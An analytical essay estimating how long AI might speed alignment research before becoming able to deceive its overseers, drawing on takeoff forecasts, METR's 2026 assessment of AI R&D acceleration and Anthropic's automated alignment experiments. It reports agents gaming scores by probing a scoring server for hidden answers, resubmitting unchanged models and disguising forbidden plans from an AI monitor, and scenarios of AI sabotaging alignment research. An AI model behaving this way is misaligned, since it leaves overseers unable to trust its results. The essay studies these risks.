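Sceptics object that a million brilliant AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Davidson and Houlden's model only partly accounts for this, because its Cobb-Douglas function sets no limit on what extra labour can achieve.

Economic estimates cited in Davidson's earlier article put such a ceiling between about 2x and 100x, but even a fairly low ceiling might not keep the window open for long. If AI could never make software research more than 6x as fast, software would drive AI progress at 3x its recent pace, and growth in computing power at the usual rate would add another 0.5x. Three years of progress would then take a little over ten months. With a limit of 2x, it would take two years. Both windows would be longer in practice, because discoveries get harder to make and extra labour could no longer compensate. Still, the window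 could be short even if the sceptics are right that there will be no explosion.

Erdil and Barnett, two sceptics whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that an explosion would last beyond one tenfold improvement in algorithms. Davidson and Houlden equate that improvement to about a year of recent progress. If the sceptics are right and K is 3, the explosion would end before the window closed, and most of the remaining progress would be slower.

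Compute may limit research less than Davidson and Houlden assume. In interviews for AI 2027, AI researchers guessed that they would work only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. In a Cobb-Douglas function, that implies an exponent on compute of about 0.22 rather than 0.5, so extra labour would speed up research more. I would not give this much weight, because the researchers were imagining a tenfold cut in compute, while full automation would leave 900 times as much labour sharing the same chips.

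Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments run on less computing power. They cite OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to run an image-recognition system of a given quality fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. If that continues, a fixed stock of chips can run ever more experiments. Davidson and Houlden add that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Growth in computing power hasn't let companies run more of these experiments, because the biggest runs have grown too, yet progress has continued. This is a fairly good argument against a hard limit, but Davidson and Houlden still thought the problem serious enough to cut r from 4 to 3.

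AI could also choose its experiments better. *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of AI 2027, describes what a 2,500x speedup might consist of. The AI would choose experiments ten times as well as people do, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that would otherwise waste half of them, and run each on a twenty-fifth of the compute. Any one of these would be remarkable, but the same breakdown makes smaller speedups look less far-fetched. An AI that chose twice as well, learned twice as much and halved the compute per experiment would get eight times as much from the same chips. AI Futures Project points out that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could also switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

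The supply of chips may not keep growing as fast as it has. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* bases one projection on the assumption that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds a year to the time needed for the next expansion. For a year or two, companies could keep enlarging their training runs at the usual rate by giving training a bigger share of their computing power, but that would leave less for experiments. So new chips might speed up an explosion less if it began in the 2030s than if it began in 2027.

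Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises a different problem, which would remain even with plenty of chips. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks the standard models are wrong to assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Some experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things to do and combine the results. He argues that there is a limit to how much research effort a field can use at any moment. Better tools, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents, raise that limit.

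The outcome depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep up with the growth of the AI workforce, the explosion goes ahead as in the standard models. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which case applies, but he still expects automated research to speed up innovation a great deal. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

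For an early-window plan, any of these limits would be good news only if it slowed capabilities research more than alignment research.

### When useful AI is already dangerous

Most of these forecasts start from the point when AI takes over coding or all of AI research. The window has to open before AI becomes dangerous, but the two may happen close together because they depend on much the same skills. To do good alignment research, an AI has to plan over long periods, understand how training changes a model's behaviour, and predict test results. It would need the same skills to pass a test dishonestly or quietly spoil an experiment.

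In AI 2027, as Lifland retells it on AXRP, AI comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027, and later that year people inside the company see signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research. In the worse of the scenario's two endings, the AI has taken over the whole research process by then and gives the next generation its own goals.

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very nearly one. They reasoned that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hardest for AI, and that a great engineer and a great scientist may differ mainly in what they know. If AI becomes useful for alignment when it is a superhuman coder and able to deceive its overseers when it is a superhuman researcher, there is a 15% chance of practically no window. Their median for the gap between the two stages was 0.3 years, and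 they gave a 10% chance that it would exceed 0.95 years. Four forecasters at the firm FutureSearch had a combined median of 0.55 years, which would lower the speedup needed to fit ten years of alignment work into the gap from 33x to 18x.

The gap could be short even without a sudden jump in ability. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which describes an earlier model, explains that AI could improve smoothly but so steeply that takeoff lasts less than a year. Some newer evidence also suggests that the gap is narrowing. One of the forecasters behind AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which the model Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, on tasks whose answers the evaluators could check. The better AI's research taste is when it automates coding, the sooner it can automate the rest of AI research.

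The table shows how much the window's length depends on where it starts and ends. The required speedups are for ten years of alignment work with no added delay.

| Forecast | Window opens with | Window closes with | Length | Required speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | Median 0.3 years | 33x |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year | 10x |
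| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Full automation of AI research | Three years' more progress | 60% chance of under a year | More than 10x, if under a year |
| Lifland, on AXRP | Automated coder | AI better than top experts at nearly every cognitive task | Median 1.25 years | 8x |
| Lifland, on AXRP | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Median 2 years | 5x |

The rows that end with superintelligence probably overstate how long the window lasts, since AI could become able to fool the people checking its work long before then.

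On the other hand, AI may be useful for alignment well before it can replace a company's coders. Kokotajlo's simplest forecast in the mid-2026 update is based on how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In his median estimate, that multiple minus one doubles every five months. He expects the automated coder to arrive when the multiple reaches 20x, which would take about sixteen months from 3x. If developers can already get good alignment research out of AI at 3x, adding those months to Lifland's 1.25 years gives a window of roughly two and a half years. This total is approximate, because medians don't strictly add up and the two men use different estimates. Fitting ten years of alignment work into that window would require an average speedup of about 4x, but the AI available in the first half would be much weaker than at the end.

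## How much is AI speeding up capabilities research in 2026?

The best public estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. That puts C, the capabilities speedup, at roughly 2 for one leading company.

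Some reported figures are larger, but they measure things other than C. Anthropic's staff think AI makes them 12 times as fast, which is an estimate of the effect on their own labour. Its engineers merge eight times as much code as they once did, which is a measure of output. A basic measure of OpenAI's models is improving seven times as fast as before, but it covers progress in only one stage of training.

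### What staff think, and what they produce

The 12x figure comes from informal Slack polls in October, in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji on how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In March, the median answer in an Anthropic survey had been 4x. According to Redwood Research, a literal 4x would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if, without AI, all its technical employees could do four hours' work in every hour.

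People outside Anthropic give lower figures. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

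METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Directly measuring how much time AI saves has become harder. Kwa reports that developers now want AI so much that METR couldn't run another randomised trial, and METR's February 2026 progress report adds that many run several agents at once, which makes individual tasks hard to time. METR's February 2026 transcript study instead had an AI estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, unaided, for each task in 5,305 coding sessions by seven METR staff. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. The study covers only tasks that people chose to give to the AI, so METR presents the method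 as a way to find an upper limit on productivity gains.

Anthropic's code figures come from counting the code its staff merged. The amount merged per person was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic calls the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa tried to estimate how much the growth in Anthropic's code overstates the growth in its researchers' output. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a comparable task. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, eight times the code is equivalent to only 4.4 times as much, and researchers' total output has risen only 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's central guess, after allowing for padding and for code that nobody would have written by hand, is 2.5x. Under the conversion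 used earlier, that implies a C of about 1.4 for mid-2026.

Code can also pass its tests and still be of little use. METR found that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

METR also compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that agents working alone could usefully spend at most a few thousand dollars, while people had put in an estimated $250,000 worth of effort. Most of the agents' contributions were adjustments to settings. The newest models METR tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so the result may already be out of date.

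### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests research taste separately from coding. It uses eight open-ended research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model or person being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had one chip and up to 40 hours of computing time.

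Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to study the relevant literature beforehand. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert. If the expert needed 23 hours of computing time to reach a certain score, the model would need ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied enormously from one problem to another. The paper reports more confidence in the trend, which is that the best models' efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

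This is a multiplier on experimental compute, so it isn't a value of C either. If labour and compute matter equally, 2.3 times the compute makes research about 1.5 times as fast. Even that estimate assumes that Anthropic's researchers choose experiments no better than the recruited experts did, they now leave every choice to the model, and the advantage holds in experiments far larger than one chip can run.

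In the same tests, recent models reach a given result much sooner than earlier ones, but the best result they can reach is improving no faster than before. The quality of the models' final answers, measured against the experts, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions and about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. It found none with a component that didn't already exist in the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of their submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a known component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to pay off, in which case the test can't show whether models have new ideas.

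Real research is also less tidy than the study's problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check. Neither the experts nor the models had to decide which problems were worth solving, and that skill may be the most valuable part of research taste.

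Despite these limits, the three-month doubling matters for the window. When Jaffe and Sherburn put it into the AI Futures Model, the chance that better taste alone would sustain an intelligence explosion rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and the result depends on the trend carrying over from one chip to a whole data centre.

### OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to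 that word. The average over all the tokens in a test set is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

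In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

A company can lower loss by training on more chips, without any better research, so the chart doesn't show that AI made OpenAI's researchers seven times as fast. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the x-axis, which would help separate the effect of better research from that of more chips.

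The slow period also makes later progress look faster by comparison. In *gw's Shortform*, the commentator gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. On this account, OpenAI also had plenty of room to make its training runs larger, so several quick improvements followed. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

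The published numbers fit gw's account quite well. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was 0.08 better than GPT-3.5, which is about as much as the first fitted line falls in nearly four years. OpenAI seems to have made most of that period's progress at the start and little afterwards. The recent pace is a little under three times the average pace since GPT-3.5, including the catch-up, rather than seven times.

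Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes, ECI and MCI, show no matching break in trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they turn a longer answer into a better one, which loss doesn't measure. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, where models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) lists this limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply that also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve.

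The acceleration still affects the length of the window, whatever caused it. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take five or six months at the recent pace, or roughly three years at the old one. If gw is right, the pace should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's assessment comes closest to measuring C because it compares how fast finished models improve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

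Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about test difficulty give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement of about 2x also draws on other evidence, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

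Nobody outside can fully check this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. METR admits, in a passage quoted by Brinsa, that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". However, Anthropic had little to gain on safety grounds from a high estimate, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

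Anthropic's own estimates have also risen. In April 2026, its system card for Mythos Preview put the acceleration well short of a doubling. The public version of its August risk report stated that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Outside forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

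#### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast overall, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest. Another said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but with AI they now try far more ideas.

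The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests instead that Anthropic's jump in late 2025 could be the same one OpenAI had in 2024, arriving later. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that speedup, and Anthropic's models had no such jump in 2024. Epoch AI likewise associates an earlier acceleration with reasoning models, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

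This is a serious objection, and it is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It may also help explain why the assessment found an acceleration of only 1.4x when METR included models from every developer. If part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up, the figure for all developers would be lower. METR offers two other possible explanations, that earlier figures understated how capable Anthropic's models were or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks.

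If better training methods caused a one-time change, Anthropic should keep improving at its new, steady rate, whereas if AI is the main cause, the rate should keep rising as the AI gets better. A year of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling happened without faster growth in training compute. This is evidence against the view that limits on computing power stop extra labour from helping much. There could still be a ceiling at several times today's pace, since Anthropic hasn't come near that speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

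### What value of C do these data support?

A reasonable range for the speedup in late 2026 is 1.3x to 3x, with a central estimate of 2x. The range is wide partly because the speedup depends on the baseline. Progress is about twice as fast as Anthropic's own past pace, but may be only 1.4 times as fast as the industry's. The industry baseline is often the better one for the formula, because estimates of K usually count years of progress at the frontier, and a developer that only catches up to the frontier doesn't bring it closer to danger.

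The estimates also rest on tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. If models have improved more slowly at open-ended work, C is lower for the abilities that work requires. An AI would need some of those abilities to deceive its overseers, so benchmark scores could make the window look shorter than it is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

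The range describes only one company. OpenAI may be in a similar position, since *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI had made engineering 1.6 times as fast at both companies earlier in the year, up from 1.4 in January. That estimate covers only engineering labour, so C would have been lower at the time.

The range makes a large difference in the worked example, which has ten years of alignment work, three years of capability progress and no added delay.

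| C | Where the value comes from | Length of window | Required speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of what METR would find unsurprising | 2.3 years | 4.3x |
| 1.4 | METR, with every developer's models included | 2.1 years | 4.7x |
| 2 | METR's central estimate for Anthropic | 1.5 years | 6.7x |
| 3 | High end of what METR would find unsurprising | 1 year | 10x |

All four rows assume that C stays constant. If C were 2 for the next year and then doubled to 4, the window would close after fifteen months instead of eighteen, and the required speedup would be 8x.

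## How much alignment research have AI systems done so far?

The most direct evidence of how much alignment research AI systems have done comes from two experiments that Anthropic published in April and August 2026. In both, teams of AI agents spent days on alignment problems, choosing their own methods and running their own tests, and got better results than the human researchers in the comparison. Neither experiment measured how much time the agents saved, and there is no estimate for alignment research comparable to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast.

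### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future AI smarter than its supervisors. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

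They scored each training method by the "performance gap recovered":

**performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)**

The best accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a method that gets the student to 65% scores 0.25, and one that gets it to 80% scores 1.

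Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace, shared findings and code with the others, and could send its predictions to a server that returned a score. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the copies reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of work.

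The researchers gave the agents some direction by assigning each one a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools (methods for studying what happens inside a model). According to Anthropic, agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas, and their best score was a little under three times the human one. Too much direction also hurt performance, as agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that chose their own. Agents with that freedom tended to test an idea on a small scale before committing to a full training run.

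To test whether the agents' discoveries worked on other tasks, the researchers applied two methods from the chat task to maths and coding, adjusting the settings but not the design. The better method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse.

They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. This was the experiment's only test on a commercial model. The method improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise, but the test was weak. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of getting predictions from the model, and they suspect the predictions weren't good enough for the method to work with. The method also wasn't the agents' best, having scored 0.78 on the original task.

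#### How the agents gamed the score

On the maths task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it had the student pick that answer and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, where the student had to judge whether a program was right, agents simply ran the program. Some agents trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points and kept the run that happened to score highest. Others extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

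Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found such tricks. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

The agents could check their scores as often as they liked, so, as Wen and colleagues concede, the test data had in effect become practice data. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high. The maths and coding results are a better guide to what the agents discovered, and they suggest that one method works fairly widely and another doesn't.

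### Ten alignment failures

In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues gave agents ten known kinds of misbehaviour to fix, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each one, the agents had to find a way to train a small open model to do better on several public tests. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original results and perfect results. A method scored zero overall unless it improved the model's results on every test.

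Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They started from a literature survey that other agents had prepared. For each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The rules forbade agents from training the model to copy good behaviour from them or from any other stronger model.

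Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did well in almost all of the researchers' automated audits.

#### The comparison with human researchers

The agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, on average, across several runs. Six experienced safety researchers proposed methods that closed 20% on average.

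That comparison exaggerates the agents' advantage. The 85% is an average of the best results from each run of about 150 attempts, while the 20% is an average of all the human proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method for deception did 20% better than the best human one, which would mean the best human proposal closed about two thirds of the gap.

The researchers also couldn't test their ideas. In total, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which Chen and colleagues then carried out. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On three of those seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed a check that the model hadn't lost too much general ability. Some of these ideas might have worked on a second attempt, and the agents had dozens. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the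 results as a direct comparison of people and agents. They see them as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find.

In a test of human guidance, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups of agents had read the same human research, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. The agents mostly improved published methods. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their attempts used one known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

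The agents produced more original methods when the researchers required it. In two extra runs, a second AI rejected any method it judged insufficiently novel. The AI judge rated the winning methods as more novel than the human proposals. In the audits, the new method for power-seeking worked much better than the ordinary one, but the new method for sycophancy worked worse.

#### What the fixes cost

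Training a model to behave better can make it less useful. In an appendix to the Anthropic Alignment Science blog version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the winning methods made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check because the samples were small, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as a failure. They acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. I'd therefore read "85% of the gap closed" as a gain that came with an uncertain loss of ability.

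#### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tried bootstrapping on a small scale. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training.

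This is the most impressive result in either experiment, because it involved a commercial model and came close to what the company's own staff had achieved. But Sonnet 5 was aiming for a good score on the same kind of audit that measured its success, whereas Anthropic's training also had to address problems outside the ten. The early model had also already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment, and they didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The two models were also very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger differences in ability.

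#### Cheating in the second experiment

An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. Some agents did more than one of these. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as results came from these attempts.

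The true number may be higher, because the monitor was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning. The company says this might not be true of future models.

### Why neither result is a speedup of the field

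To calculate a speedup from the April experiment, we would need to know how long people would have taken to reach 0.97, and nobody has tried. The agents were six times as fast if the two researchers would have needed a month, and 73 times as fast if they would have needed a year. The researchers worked for seven days, perhaps 112 hours in total, which is about a seventh of the time the agents spent. They used that time to tune old methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

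The August timings show a smaller speedup. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea for each failure, and the people had up to eight hours to come up with their ideas. Comparing only elapsed time gives a speedup of about 1.25x, but the agents' hours also included writing the code, training the models and testing them.

The agents have a clearer advantage on cost. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour running each agent, not counting the chips used for training. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day. A company that can buy research labour this cheaply can have a very large labour multiplier, though not an equally large speedup.

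Both experiments also used outcome-gradable problems, whose solutions a computer can score automatically. Anthropic calls weak-to-strong supervision "unusually well-suited to automation" for this reason, and says most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. For example, Bowkis and colleagues want an estimate of whether the next model is scheming, and no automatic test can score that estimate.

People also chose the problems and built the tests. Wen and colleagues put "substantial effort" into making their tests hard to cheat. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each test. Neither the 800 hours nor the 6.4 hours includes this work, but a research project can't start without it.

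Suppose people need four weeks to build a good test and would then need twelve weeks to do the research themselves. If agents can do the research in five days, that part of the project goes about 17 times as fast. But the whole project still takes a little under five weeks instead of sixteen, a 3.4x speedup. If a third of all alignment work consisted of projects like this and the rest went no faster, the field would speed up by only 1.3x. Later projects might gain more by reusing the test, at least until models become too good for it.

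Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it hoped to overcome this limit. A method that worked in every domain could help people train agents for research that has no automatic score, such as planning a research project. The mixed results on coding and the failure on Sonnet 4 suggest the agents haven't found such a method yet.

### Results from other groups

Google DeepMind published a similar result in January 2026. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and need very little compute. The team's starting design missed 88% of these requests in very long prompts.

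They gave this design to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between the starting design's error rate and the best a probe could achieve. Its final design missed 5% of the attacks in long prompts. The researchers' own best design performed about as well overall, and AlphaEvolve independently found one of the ideas they used.

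Kramár and colleagues conclude that AI can already automate some safety research, but they describe how much human work this took. They had to design the scoring, run a small trial, find out why the results didn't hold up on other tests, fix the problem and run it again. In a related project, AlphaEvolve was supposed to find prompts that get past a model's safeguards, but it learned to write prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing reply as a success. Their result is also about preventing misuse, which is a different problem from making a model pursue the right goals.

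#### Interpretability

Agents have done less well at interpretability, although some of this work can be scored too. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding "features", patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as the Portuguese language. For each of 20 concepts, an agent had to search more than 131,000 features and choose the one that fitted best. The benchmark scored the agents' choices against those of human experts.

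In a study by Tan and colleagues, the best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for the experts. The agents were nearly as good at finding a feature that was active when a concept was present and inactive otherwise, scoring up to 92.9 against 98.9. The gap was wider when the test was whether strengthening the feature made the model express the concept, with a top agent score of 31.5 against 57.8 for the experts. The researchers found that agents designed sensible experiments but often misread the measurements. More capable models generally did better, so newer ones may already have narrowed the gap. The study compares the quality of the work and doesn't measure how much time an agent would save.

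Even a good score can be misleading. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that explains which parts of a model perform a given task. Its explanations seemed about as good as those in published expert work, but the agent might have remembered the published answers, and the experts' explanations were themselves partly subjective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current tools for looking inside models have not clearly helped such agents.

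Checking other people's research may suit agents better. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built agents that assess an interpretability study by examining its code and data as well as the paper, as described in *The Story is Not the Science*. The agents agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. This could save researchers time, although someone still has to decide who is right when the agents and judges disagree.

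#### Choosing the question and building the test

The evidence is even weaker for the jobs that people did in Anthropic's experiments. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) looked at agents that create new benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found that human ideas made no difference, but their agents already had a test and needed a method that would score well on it. Deciding what a test should measure is a different skill. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents aren't good enough at locating where another agent has cheated, which they would need to do to police one another.

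*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a clearer failure. Agents spent six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and AI use trying to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' own authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them. The agents could do the engineering, but they misjudged what would count as publishable, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research design and were bad at backing out of dead ends. Two papers are a small sample, and AI has since improved. Still, the agents were weak in the abilities a researcher needs most when no score shows whether the work is going well.

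OpenAI's data on its own researchers support the same conclusion. Agents there now do more of every kind of research work than they did in January, but very little of what they write is high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### How much faster do researchers say they are?

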